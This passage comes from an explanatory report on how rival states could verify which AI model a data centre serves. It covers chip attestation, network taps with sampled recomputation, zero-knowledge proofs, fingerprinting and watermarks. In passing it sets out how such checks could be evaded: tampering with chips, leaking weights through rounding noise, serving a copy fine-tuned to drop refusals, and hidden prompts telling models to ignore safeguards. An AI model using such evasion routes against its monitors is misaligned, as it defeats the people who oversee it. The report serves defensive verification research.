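| Examining a model's internal workings | Eight H200s | 33–38% | McCann-Sayles and Verma |

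All three sources come from people at companies that sell confidential computing, and Yin and Wang's B300 figures are from single runs. But the sources are consistent in their explanation, and a state that wanted an agreement would be unlikely to abandon it over a 3% slowdown. None of these tests measured whether the protection withstands an attack.

Confidential computing is already an ordinary commercial product. Tech Edition lists Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave, IBM Cloud and Lambda among the cloud companies adopting Nvidia's version, and Google Cloud has software that accepts attestation reports from one or more GPUs.

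The best-known trial in AI oversight is much smaller. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, ran it with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how they used a protected H100 on Microsoft Azure to run a test without either side seeing the other's files. The old public model GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows of a biology dataset for the institute's secret questions. The trial showed that two organisations could approve a joint computation in 28 minutes. Nvidia and Microsoft ran the attestation services. Trask and colleagues point out that anyone could run such a service, but the participants would have to trust whoever did.

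### What State B has to trust

A signed report is only as reliable as the chip that signed it, and several parties handle the chip before State B sees a report.

| State B has to trust | What could go wrong | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The designer | The design contains a deliberate or accidental flaw | Experts from both states review an open design |
| The factory | It builds something other than the approved design | Inspectors watch production and take random chips apart |
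| The key | Someone extracts it and signs false reports in that chip's name | Inspectors match chips to a register and look for damage |
| The firmware | Approved code has a flaw that undermines the report | Independent testers examine it, and State B rejects old versions |
| The site | State A tampers with chips in its possession | Seals, cameras and surprise inspections |

State B could carry out few of the design checks on current products. Nvidia keeps most of its system secret, so Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct it from patents, public documents and the messages that pass between its parts. They note that researchers have found several flaws in the CPU protections from both AMD and Intel. If the CPU's TEE fails, so does the GPU's protection. For checks on the factory, Baker and colleagues list matching a scanned chip to its published design as a problem that still needs research.

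The biggest difference between commerce and arms control is who controls the site. A business mostly wants protection from a curious employee, a hacked server or another customer. State A would have the chips for years, along with good laboratories and a strong motive. In 2025 and 2026, researchers with physical access to machines defeated commercial TEEs. The vendors say these products are not meant to withstand sophisticated physical attacks, and Gu and colleagues' account of Nvidia's security model also puts such attacks out of scope. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that existing AI chips might not be secure enough against well-resourced states.

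### Tamper-evident or tamper-proof?

Ansari's survey rates 20 hardware mechanisms for AI governance on a four-point scale: currently deployable, near-term, requires research and development, and speculative. It rates remote attestation built on existing commercial TEEs as near-term, but a version that could resist a state with physical access as requiring research and development.

But Ansari thinks an agreement can work even if the chips can be broken. The survey separates three kinds of adversary. Companies that want to avoid rules will mostly attack software, and well-resourced groups outside government may also attack some chips physically. For both, it is enough that cheating costs more than complying. A state can break into almost any individual chip, so the aim there is tamper-evidence, which means that an attack should leave traces inspectors can find later. Ansari compares this with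 the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

A hypothetical example shows why this could work. State A has 10,000 registered chips and tampers with 1,000 of them so that they report M while running something else. Inspectors take 30 chips at random to a laboratory. If the laboratory always detects tampering, the chance of finding at least one tampered chip is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. If it detects only half of the tampered chips it examines, the chance is still about 79%. State A could avoid detection by tampering with very few chips, but then it couldn't serve another model at scale.

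Sampling works less well against a flaw introduced during design or manufacturing, which Ansari considers the more serious threat from states. Every chip would then share the flaw, so inspectors could not find it by comparing chips with each other. They would have to compare the samples with a design that both states had approved.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses a proposal for purpose-built hardware, called flexHEGs, that puts a separate "guarantee processor" next to the AI chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor can produce verifiable reports of what the AI chip has done. It could also enforce rules, though a state might object more strongly to enforcement than to reporting.

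Aarne and Petrie doubt that existing commercial security chips would be good enough. Chip makers design for less dangerous opponents and hurry to release products, and buyers are poorly placed to judge the security. Aarne and Petrie consider two alternatives. The states could design a new system together and justify every choice to each other, which would make it harder to slip in a hidden weakness. Or each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor. Everything would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Aarne and Petrie hope the second processor would add only modestly to the overhead, for example by raising it from 5% to 10%.

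Opponents of this approach argue that rival states will never trust a common chip. Experts can confirm that a processor does what its design says, but it is far harder to prove that its billions of transistors do nothing else. Governments may also want an agreement sooner than new chips could reach the data centres. On this view, each state should use processors it trusts and check the other's results. The only shared equipment would be parts simple enough to take apart, such as the splitters that copy the light in a cable for a network tap.

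Aarne and Petrie already concede part of this, since in their two-processor design neither bloc has to trust the other's processor. The remaining dispute is over how much the shared part has to do. In their design, something still has to compare the two outputs, and both blocs must trust the enclosure around it. They suggest nesting several enclosures, each made by a different bloc. A light splitter is much easier to inspect than nested enclosures, but it can't show what a chip has loaded, so the Verifier would have to work that out from the traffic.

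For an agreement in the next few years, the opponents have the better case. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take between 18 months and four years to develop and another four years to become widespread, so even if work began now, they would not be widespread until 2032 at the earliest. Scher and Thiergart were more hopeful about one version of flexHEGs, which they thought engineers could design and test in under two years and add to existing chips. But in April 2026 Ansari reported that nobody had yet built the flexHEG design or tested it against physical attacks. The longer-term case for flexHEGs is stronger, because a report from inside the machine can show directly which weights the machine loaded.

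### Which identity claims attestation can support

Between companies, attestation can already support the claim that a server started with approved code and can load only the weights with a specific root hash. A hospital that buys access to M from a cloud company could use it to check that the company hasn't substituted a cheaper version. The developer can also protect the weights by encrypting them and releasing the key only to a machine that passes attestation. The hospital and the developer still have to trust the chipmakers and assume that the cloud company won't take its own servers apart to deceive them. That assumption is usually reasonable, because the company could lose customers and a court can enforce its contract. Ansari rates attestation of AI work inside TEEs as a strong fit for industry self-regulation and domestic regulation, but applicable only with caveats to agreements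 between states.

Between hostile states, the value of a report depends on who made the chip. If State A designed and built it, State B has little reason to believe what it signs. If a company in State B made it, State B has more reason to believe the report, although State A still possesses the chip and could tamper with it. State A, in turn, may fear that the chip leaks its secrets or contains a hidden off switch.

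With today's hardware, State B could therefore accept the more limited claim that the registered chips reported M when challenged, and that State A would have needed a serious technical effort to fake that report. Such a report would reveal honest mistakes, and it would often expose a company that was cheating without its government's help. To verify that a determined State A is running M, State B would need to combine the report with physical inspections and a second method that doesn't rely on the same chips.

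## Can recomputing sampled outputs show which model produced them?

State B can also check an identity claim by recomputation, without relying on anything State A's chips report. It runs a sampled piece of declared work again on trusted machines and compares the results. For example, if State A says that M wrote a certain answer, State B can run M on the same question and see whether the answers match. A match is good evidence no matter who made the chips in State A's data centre.

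State A won't send M's weights or its users' conversations to State B. And if State A could choose which answers to show, it would choose ones that M really produced. The proposed solution to both problems is to record everything that enters and leaves the data centre in a form that State A can't alter later, then rerun a small random sample of it in a sealed room that releases only a verdict.

### Recording everything and checking a sample

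Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, give a detailed design for the recording. With the sealed room added, the whole scheme works like this:

1. Every cable between the data centre and the outside world passes through a gateway. Network taps in the gateway hash the traffic in both directions, so they cover both the users' questions and the answers.
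2. The gateway sends State B the hashes and nothing else. State A stores the original traffic for as long as the agreement requires.
3. State B picks some of the hashes at random. State A must produce the matching originals.
4. The originals go into the sealed room, along with M's weights and settings. Machines there check the weights against the root hash in M's manifest and run M again on the recorded questions.
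5. The room reports whether the answers match.

State A doesn't know in advance which hashes State B will pick, so it has to keep honest records of everything.

The design doesn't require both states to trust the same processor. State B supplies the device that computes the hashes, and State A will worry that it could send out other data too. A passive optical splitter, which contains no electronics, gives State A a copy of everything the device sends. State A computes the same hashes itself and checks that the device sent nothing else. State A controls a second device that evens out the timing of the hashes, and another splitter lets State B confirm that this device hasn't changed them.

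The gateway also has to stop State A from hiding messages in ordinary traffic. It overwrites the parts of each data packet that could carry extra information and releases packets on a fixed schedule. Some replacement values have to be random. To generate them, each state commits to a number before either reveals theirs, and the gateway combines the two so that neither state controls the result.

The taps record only what crosses the boundary of the data centre. A secret job could still run inside, but the design aims to make it infeasible to get the results out. That requires guards, cameras and inspections to ensure that the gateway is the only way out, a problem Cankaya and colleagues leave to others. They had also not yet built the gateway. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, whereas a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second.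 They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, and they note that financial regulators and armed forces already use the main components.

### Inside the sealed room

The sealed room is on State A's premises, and all its connections are monitored. Each state brings a computer it trusts. State A can let State B's computer handle the weights because State A sees everything that leaves the room and can check that only the agreed verdict does.

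Running a frontier model takes powerful AI chips, and State B may not trust any that are available. It can still use them if it controls what they receive. State B's own simple computer sends the chips the recorded question but withholds the recorded answer, so a rigged chip has no answer to copy. The same computer then compares the chips' output with the recorded answer. The same room could also be used to screen conversations for forbidden uses, although that would test a claim about how the model behaves rather than about which model is running.

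### Why an honest rerun can give a different answer

AI chips round every intermediate result, so the order of operations can change the final one. State B therefore can't just check that the two answers are identical, as it could if computers did exact arithmetic. Suppose a machine keeps four significant digits and adds 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 1,000 + 0.4, it rounds the sum to 1,000, and adding the second 0.4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 1,000.8 rounds to 1,001.

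The order in which a chip adds numbers may depend on how many other requests it is handling, and it also varies between chips and software versions. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts, the choice of parts can also depend on the other requests in the batch. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which word comes next, after which the two texts diverge. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one large model, run 1,000 times on the same prompt and always taking the most likely next token, produced 80 different outputs.

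State B therefore has to distinguish rounding noise from a different model. Karvonen and colleagues developed Token-DiFR, short for "token divergence from reference", to do this. State B's machine processes the question and State A's recorded answer together, and at each position works out which token M would have chosen given everything before it. One early difference then doesn't spoil the rest of the comparison, as it could if State B generated its own answer and compared the two texts. Processing a finished text also takes less computing time than generating one, because the chip can process all the positions in parallel. Karvonen and colleagues put the gain at three to five times the throughput.

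### How Token-DiFR scores an answer

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The serving software usually picks a token at random, favouring high logits. In a common method called Gumbel-Max sampling, the software draws a random number for each token, adds it to that token's logit and picks the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, a starting value that always generates the same sequence. If State B knows the seed, it can draw the same numbers, which removes almost all the randomness.

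For each position, the Token-DiFR score is:

score = (ℓ[v] + T·g[v]) − (ℓ[c] + T·g[c])

Here v is the token the Verifier's calculation selects and c is the token the Prover claims. ℓ is the logit, g is the random number and T is the temperature, which controls how much the randomness counts. If the two tokens are the same, the score is zero. Otherwise it is the amount by which c fell short of v in the Verifier's calculation.

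In an invented example, M can continue a sentence with only two tokens, "clean" or "ready", and the temperature is 1:

| | Logit | Random number, seed 1 | Total, seed 1 | Random number, seed 2 | Total, seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ready" | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| "clean" | 1.5 | 0.7 | 2.2 | −0.3 | 1.2 |

With seed 1, State B expects "clean". If State A's record has "ready" instead, the score is only 0.1, which rounding could explain. With seed 2, State B expects "ready". If the record has "clean" instead, the score is 2.2, which is far too large for rounding to explain. Without the seed, State B would know only that M picks "clean" about 38% of the time, so it would have no reason to object in either case.

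State A shouldn't be able to choose the seed after seeing the answer, because it could then look for one that fits. The two states could generate seeds jointly, as they do the gateway's random numbers.

One token is weak evidence, so State B caps extreme scores and averages over many tokens. It then compares the average with a threshold based on runs it knows are honest.

### How well it works

Karvonen and colleagues tested three open models, two with about 8 billion parameters and one with 30 billion. They collected roughly a million tokens from each of nine set-ups per model. Some were honest but used different chips or software, and others had one deliberate change. In the honest set-ups, more than 98% of the tokens matched exactly, and where they differed there were usually only two or three alternatives.

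They measured detection by AUC, the area under a curve that plots detections against false alarms. An AUC of 1 means the score separates honest and altered runs perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than chance. They considered only thresholds that wrongly flag at most 1% of honest batches.

| Change | Tokens that Token-DiFR needed |
|---|---|
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | About 300, for an AUC above 0.999 |
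| Wrong random seed | 100–500 |
| 8-bit rounding of the model's working memory of the conversation | 1,000–5,000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | A few thousand; unreliable on the 30-billion-parameter model when the honest runs mixed chip types |

As the last row shows, if State B accepts results from several types of chip, it has to tolerate more noise, which makes small changes harder to detect. The Verifier reliably detected even the smallest changes when it used the same chips and software as the Prover. An agreement should therefore require the sealed room to use the same type of chip as the data centre.

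It also has to define which setups count as honest. Karvonen and colleagues left one widely used software library out of their main comparison because its results differed so much from the reference. The deviations were about as large as those from the 8-bit rounding they were trying to detect.

Replacing M with an unrelated model should be easier to detect than rounding M to 4 bits, which is a subtle change. A lightly fine-tuned copy of M is more worrying, because if someone had trained away its refusals about pathogens and little else, it might agree with M on nearly every ordinary conversation. With the smaller changes in these experiments, more than 95% of tokens often still matched. State B would have a better chance of detecting such a copy if some of its samples came from conversations on the subjects the agreement covers.

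### Why activations are not enough

State B can learn far more from each token if State A also records some of M's activations, the numbers that pass between the model's layers. Complete activations take up a lot of space, so Karvonen and colleagues compress them into a few numbers with a random projection that roughly preserves distances. This version, Activation-DiFR, detected 4-bit rounding with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens.

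But activations don't show that M generated the text. M can process text that a person or another model wrote, and doing so produces genuine activations. When State B runs M on the same text, the activations match, which shows only that M processed the text at some point. Token-DiFR with a fixed seed tests whether M generated it, because text from another source will often contain tokens that M would not have sampled with that seed.

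For a business customer, checking activations may be enough. A company that secretly serves a cheaper model would also have to run the real one to produce the right activations, so it would save nothing. State A might be willing to pay to run both models, so State B also needs the token check.

### Making the rerun exact

Any tolerance for rounding noise lets State A vary its outputs slightly, and it could use those variations to send hidden information past the gateway. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could still get through. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens per second could leak 40 megabits per second in the worst case, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

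An exact rerun would remove this freedom. It is possible when the chips, software and batch size are the same. Cankaya and colleagues note that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has released software that allows exact reruns of a frontier model, apparently with little loss of speed. State A would have to log how it grouped requests and divided the model among chips, and which software versions and seeds it used.

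*EigenAI* (Ribeiro Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system that checks outputs by rerunning requests exactly. Each request fixes the type of GPU, the driver, the software and the seed, so every honest rerun gives the same bytes. A checker then only has to compare two files, and one honest checker is enough to expose a false answer. EigenAI reruns requests inside trusted execution environments, which rival states would need to replace with something like the sealed room.

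Exact reruns would also make disputes easier to settle. State A can always blame a bad statistical score on noise, but when reruns should match exactly, even one differing byte needs an explanation. The cause may still be a hardware fault.

### How many outputs should State B check?

Suppose a fraction p of State A's outputs didn't come from M, and State B checks n outputs at random. If every check is reliable, the chance that all n pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. So if all n outputs pass, State B can be 95% confident that less than about 3/n of State A's outputs didn't come from M. If 300 outputs all pass, that limit is about 1%.

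The size of the data centre doesn't appear in the formula. Three hundred checks give the same assurance for a million outputs as for a billion, which is why sampling is affordable at all. But the cost rises steeply for rare violations:

| Share of bad outputs | Clean checks needed to rule it out (95% confidence) | Chance that 300 checks find one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 95% |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 26% |
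| 0.01% | 30,000 | 3% |
| One in a million | 3,000,000 | 0.03% |

If a service answers a billion requests a day and a forbidden model produces one in a million of the answers, that model produces 1,000 answers a day. At 300 checks a day, State B would wait about nine years on average to find one. At three million checks a day, it would probably find one within a day. That would mean checking only 0.3% of the traffic, which a large service could support if the sealed room were big enough.

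Sampling can't help if a single answer matters, because State B would have to check 950 million out of a billion answers to have a 95% chance of finding it. And if M itself wrote the dangerous answer, recomputing it would produce a match. Recomputation is therefore much better suited to showing that State A isn't serving another model at scale than to showing that nobody ever received a particular kind of help.

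The 3/n rule also assumes that every check gives the right result. If a threshold flags 1% of honest samples, 300 checks will produce about three false alarms even if State A has done nothing wrong, and all 300 will pass only about 5% of the time. If a check catches only half of bad outputs, 300 clean checks put the upper limit on the share of bad outputs at 2% instead of 1%. The parties would need a stricter threshold, longer samples and an agreed procedure for rechecking flagged samples before anyone makes an accusation.

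### Systems that use tools

M's manifest includes a web search tool, and the same search may return different results later. State A can record what the tool returned and use that recording in the sealed room in place of a live search. The rerun then tests how M responded to the recorded result, but it can't show that the tool actually returned that result. If the tool is outside the data centre, the gateway's hashes can at least confirm that those bytes came in through the cable at that time.

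An agreement would do better to record every call to M with its seed and check the calls one at a time than to rerun the whole process and accept any answer with a similar meaning. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (Alimoğlu, 2026) tested the second method on a small question-answering system. A fixed similarity threshold accepted 44 of 45 honest repetitions and rejected 104 of 105 answers that belonged to other questions, but it accepted 27 of 29 fabricated answers to the same question. More reruns didn't help, because the threshold was too loose. A new threshold derived for each execution rejected 19 of the 29.

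### Could a mathematical proof replace the sealed room?

A zero-knowledge proof lets State A show that the committed weights produced a particular answer without disclosing the weights to anyone. State B can check the proof on an ordinary computer, without needing a sealed room or having to trust State A's chips.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how these proofs work. The software turns every step of the model's calculation into equations over a finite set of whole numbers. State A commits to the weights and all the intermediate results, then has to answer random challenges about them. If any step was false, the answers will almost certainly be inconsistent. The method takes a lot of computation and memory because AI chips are designed for short, approximate numbers, while the proofs need exact ones and must cover every intermediate result. For one fine-tuning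 step on a model with 7 billion parameters, the software allocated about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total.

The time this approach takes has fallen very quickly. In late 2025, Karvonen and colleagues quoted 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters and considered the approach impractical.

| System | Model | Proving time per token | Hardware | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose compiler (2025) | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 2,646 s | Not given | Karvonen and colleagues |
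| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | 0.39 s | One A100 | Xia and colleagues |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 and Gemma 3, up to 270 million | 0.34–0.94 s | Ordinary servers | Xia and colleagues |
| Attestable (vendor's figure) | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 0.019 s | One H100 | Xia and colleagues |
| FlashProve (November 2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 0.009 s | One H100 | Razzaq |

The systems make different security assumptions, and part of the large gap between the first two rows comes from how proving time is counted. zkLLM takes 803 seconds to prove one pass over a text of 2,048 tokens, or 0.39 seconds per token. If it had to prove a separate pass for each new token, a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days.

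FlashProve is the newest of these systems. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as a possible part of a toolkit for checking agreements on the pace of AI development. It proves 110 tokens per second on one H100, according to Razzaq's *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (2026). *Sable* (2026), which describes a rival system, adjusts for model size by dividing the proving time for each token by the number of parameters active for that token. By this measure, FlashProve takes 0.56 trillionths of a second per active parameter per token, compared with 30.2 for zkLLM on an older chip.

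*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the overhead as 70 to 95 times. Proving every answer would still be impractical, but State B needs proofs for only a sample. At 110 tokens per second, a single H100 would take about 47 minutes to prove 300 answers of 1,024 tokens each.

A more basic problem is that these proofs usually cover a whole-number approximation of the model, while the real service uses rounded decimals. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that the two can disagree on long texts or when two tokens are nearly tied, and then an honest provider can't produce a proof. Song's alternative leaves the service unchanged and proves randomly chosen parts of the real calculation. With the default settings, though, a provider could get almost half of the calculation wrong and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10%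 takes 2,073 samples instead of 315, and about 6.6 times as much work. One of Song's proofs, for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, took 450 seconds on a GPU.

Other researchers accept a weaker guarantee to save time. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) compares its method with zkLLM on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. zkLLM took 388 seconds, while the lighter method committed to the whole calculation in 5.8 milliseconds and revealed only sampled parts of it. But the lighter method's proofs include some of the model's weights, so State A would probably still want to keep the proofs in a sealed room.

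For an agreement in the next year or two, recomputation is the better choice, because it tests the model as State A serves it and each check takes little more computation than ordinary use. But the computation that zero-knowledge proofs require is a much weaker objection to them than it was in 2025. If State A were willing to serve a whole-number version of M, sampled proofs could already replace the recomputation part of the sealed room, though not the taps, because State B would still need a complete record to sample from.

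### The pilots

Amodo's rack of H200 chips is a pilot of this scheme, since it combines network taps with DiFR. According to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, the company is working separately on hashing data packets, designing taps, analysing power use and wiping memory so that an inspector can confirm it. Lucid Computing's testbed has a different purpose. A government-funded team attacks the equipment there and has technical authority over the test plan, so the company can't steer the team towards easy tests. The article describes both projects as under way and gives no results from either.

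A rack is large enough to test whether taps keep up with the traffic and how often a rerun fails to match the original output even when the operator is honest. Such a test would give much less evidence about whether guards and inspectors could keep a whole data centre sealed for years.

### Why training is harder

Serving a model divides into separate answers, each of which one machine or a small group can rerun. In training, by contrast, thousands of chips work on the same weights and constantly exchange updates. Little of this traffic leaves the building, so network taps at the boundary would miss most of it, and taps between the machines would have to handle far more data.

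State B would most naturally rerun the stretch of training between two checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that developers save from time to time. But a stretch may take the entire cluster hours to compute, and rounding differences accumulate because each step starts from the result of the one before. State B would therefore need either exact reruns or a carefully set limit on how much two correctly performed runs can differ.

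Sampling also saves much less computation. Suppose a training run has 1,000 stretches of equal size. If State B reruns 30 of them, or 3% of the run, and finds nothing wrong, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 10% are bad. To lower that limit to 1%, it would have to rerun about 260 stretches, or 26% of the run. Even then, a short period of training on forbidden weapons data could fall in a stretch that State B didn't rerun.

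Zero-knowledge proofs are further from a solution for training than for serving. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) instead proves that a committed checkpoint reaches a claimed score on text the auditor chooses. For its largest model, the calculation took about 131 seconds on a 512-token text. The work required doesn't depend on how long training lasted, but the proof doesn't show what data or how much computing went into the model.

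Some newer training methods might make recomputation easier. They let separate groups of chips work alone for long periods and combine their results only occasionally, so State B could rerun one group's share without borrowing the whole cluster. But the same methods would also make it easier to spread a training run across several small, undeclared sites.

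## Can a model be identified by its answers alone?

Attestation and recomputation both need State A's cooperation. If State A serves M to the public, State B can also open an account, ask questions and try to identify the model from its answers. Most research on this comes from commercial settings, where many customers reach a model through a reseller and can't see which model is running. A smaller model, or the same model with rounded weights, costs less to run, so a dishonest reseller has a motive to substitute one.

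There are four main methods:

| Method | What the tester looks for | What must exist beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Passive fingerprint | Habits that match those of a known model | A library of known models' habits |
| Equality test | Any difference between the service's answers and a trusted copy's | The trusted copy, or a record of its answers |
| Implanted pairs | Odd replies to secret questions | Training by the developer |
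| Watermark | A secret pattern in the choice of words | A change to how the developer's software picks words |

### Passive fingerprints

Language models are bad at choosing at random. In *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, July 2026), Qwen3-Max returned 42 every time it was asked for a random number between 1 and 100, while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly returned 47 and Llama 3.3 mostly returned 53. The study put ten such questions, each calling for a one-word answer, to 165 models in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. Most models answered each question 30 times in each language. The study took about 326,000 requests and cost $34.

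Bruckner measured the distance between two models' answers on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no answers in common). A model that answers "heads" 90% of the time is about 0.15 away from one that answers "heads" half the time. Two halves of the same model's answers were typically 0.14 apart, while the answers of two different models were typically 0.46 apart.

The fingerprint was only moderately good at finding a model's relatives. When Bruckner matched each model to its nearest neighbour, the two came from the same family 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% by chance. The fingerprint was better at checking a claimed identity. With the threshold set so that the test rejected true claims as often as it accepted false ones, the error rate was 7.3% (the equal error rate).

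Bruckner had to leave out models that always reason before they answer, because their visible answer follows hidden reasoning and isn't the model's immediate response. That is a serious gap for an agreement about frontier models, many of which work this way.

System prompts also make identification harder, since they can change how a model answers. In *AdaptPrint*, Li, Zhang and Meng (2026) tried to overcome this by asking questions from the service's own field, building further prompts from its answers, and comparing the results with those of 27 candidate models. Across 18 system prompts, the method identified the right model 80.6% of the time, 32.5 percentage points more than an earlier baseline method. The right model was among its top five guesses 92.1% of the time.

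### Testing whether two services give the same answers

An equality test doesn't try to name the model. It only asks whether a service's answers could have come from the same source as those of a trusted copy. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, put the same prompts to both many times and counted, for each pair of answers, the positions at which the text was the same. They then calculated:

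difference = (average match within the copy's answers) + (average match within the service's answers) − 2 × (average match between the two)

Suppose two answers from the copy agree on average at 20 positions, two from the service at 22, and one from each at 15. The difference between the two sets is then 20 + 22 − (2 × 15) = 12. It would be close to zero if both sets came from the same model. To find out how large a difference chance could produce, the tester can repeatedly pool the answers, split them at random into two sets and recalculate the difference. If the real difference is larger than 95% of these recalculated ones, the test flags the service, so it should wrongly flag about 5% of services that match the copy.

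With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as rounded weights or a watermark. It also had a better than 50% chance of detecting fine-tuning after just one pass through 1,000 training examples, even when the training data was computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

The rank-based uniformity test needs only one answer per prompt from the service. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) took 100 answers to each prompt from a local copy of the model. They scored these and the service's answer by how predictable the words were under the local copy, then noted where the service's answer ranked among the 100. If the two models are the same, the service's answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so over 100 prompts the ranks should spread out evenly.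 If the ranks bunch together, the models differ.

Zhu and colleagues varied the share of answers that came from the substitute from none to all, and reported the average chance of detection across that range. The average was 0.86 to 0.90 for hidden system prompts that tell the model to ignore its safeguards, 0.39 to 0.64 for rounding to 4 bits, and only 0.05 to 0.13 for rounding to 8 bits. The test was set to raise false alarms 5% of the time, so an average of 0.05 means it detected nothing. Recomputation with a known random seed is much more sensitive.

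The uniformity test also requires the weights, or at least the copy's word probabilities, so an outsider can use it only on openly published models. Gao and colleagues' test needs only text. In the running example, the examiners could record a large set of M's answers when they evaluate it, and State B could later compare the public service's answers with that record.

In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (October 2026) describe a cheaper test that combines the two approaches above by running an equality test on a model's habits. They asked five multiple-choice questions with no right answer, such as picking a letter or a colour, 50 times each. For each question, they used a standard chi-squared test to compare the answer counts with 1,000 stored answers from a trusted service. They then combined the five results so that one very clear difference was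 enough to raise a flag.

They tested 16 recent models, substituting each for each of the others, which made 240 pairs. On average, the evidence clearly distinguished every substitution from honest service, including swaps between models from the same developer. For the four models they studied most closely, more than 99.5% of decisions were correct. An audit of those models cost between $0.003 and $0.048, plus at most $0.96 to collect the stored answers. In simulations, the method could also identify the substitute if it was one of the 16, and estimate the share of requests it answered.

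### Same weights, different settings

Those results come from services that used the same settings as the reference. Miao and colleagues also tested the same models with different settings. When a system prompt made a small request about style, such as answering in lowercase, the test flagged DeepSeek Flash at least 99% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed more often, at least 69% of the time after minor changes.

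*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared four tests on five open models, each given one of three system prompts: a single space, a short standard greeting to the model, or about 50 tokens of customer-service instructions. The models' weights were unchanged, so any flag was a false alarm about the weights.

| Test | Wrong flags out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Model equality testing | 10 (67%) |
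| Rank-based uniformity test | 8 (53%) |
| An adapted version of LLMmap, a fingerprinting program | 3 (20%) |
| Wang and colleagues' own test | 1 (7%) |

Even the single space caused model equality testing to flag three of the five models. The test that did best raised one wrong flag in 15 trials, which is compatible with a true rate of wrong flags anywhere from under 1% to about 32%. It offers the model several tools that do the same job, such as Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo for sending an email, and records which one the model picks rather than how it words its answers. In a separate experiment, this test distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 models.

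Hidden prompts are common. Wang and colleagues scanned 75 services on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, and found that 44% departed from the model's official prompt format. They detected this by comparing the number of tokens the services reported for each request with their own counts. State B could use the same check to see whether a flag might come from added instructions.

Whether such a flag is an error depends on what State A promised. If it promised only to run M's weights, a new system prompt is irrelevant and the tool test is the better choice. If it promised to run everything in the manifest, a new system prompt is a breach, and a test that detects a single added space is working as intended. State B still could not tell from that test which entry in the manifest had changed.

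### Marks that the developer adds

A developer can also train a model to give a particular reply to a secret question that nobody would ask by accident. Anyone who knows the question can then ask it of a service suspected of using the model. Suppose a developer implants ten such questions, and an unrelated model would give each expected reply by chance one time in 1,000. If the matches are independent, the chance that an unrelated model gets five or more right is about one in four trillion. A handful of matches is therefore very strong evidence that the suspected model came from the developer's, as long as the questions have stayed secret.

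A related method needs no training because the developer searches for questions to which the model already gives a peculiar answer. This seems to work less well. In a benchmark of 149 models, Shao and colleagues found that one such method recognised only 22.7% of a model's derivatives at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

A watermark is embedded in the text itself. In one common scheme, which Gao and colleagues used in their experiments, the software uses a secret key and the preceding text to sort the possible next tokens into favoured and unfavoured ones, then slightly raises the scores of the favoured ones. Readers don't notice, but someone with the key can count the favoured tokens. If half of all tokens are favoured at each step, ordinary text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 favoured ones. Fewer than one in a billion ordinary texts of that length would contain 150.

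This kind of watermark comes from the software that picks the words, not from the weights. If someone steals M's weights and runs them on other software, the text won't carry the watermark. If State A runs a different model on the same software, that model's text will carry it too. The watermark is therefore evidence of which company's service wrote a text, but much weaker evidence of which model did. State A should also list the watermark in M's manifest, because turning on a watermark changes the answers enough for an equality test to flag the service.

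Finding either kind of mark is good evidence of origin, but failing to find one shows little. The text may be too short, someone may have edited it, further training may have erased the implanted replies, or the developer may never have added a mark. So if State B didn't find M's mark in a service, that wouldn't prove the service isn't running M.

The developer also decides what to mark. That suits a company looking for stolen copies, since it has every reason to mark its model properly. In an agreement, however, State A would be marking its own model to satisfy State B, and the mark itself would not prevent State A from putting the same mark in a second model. State B would have to compare the weights to rule that out.

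### What audits of resold models have found

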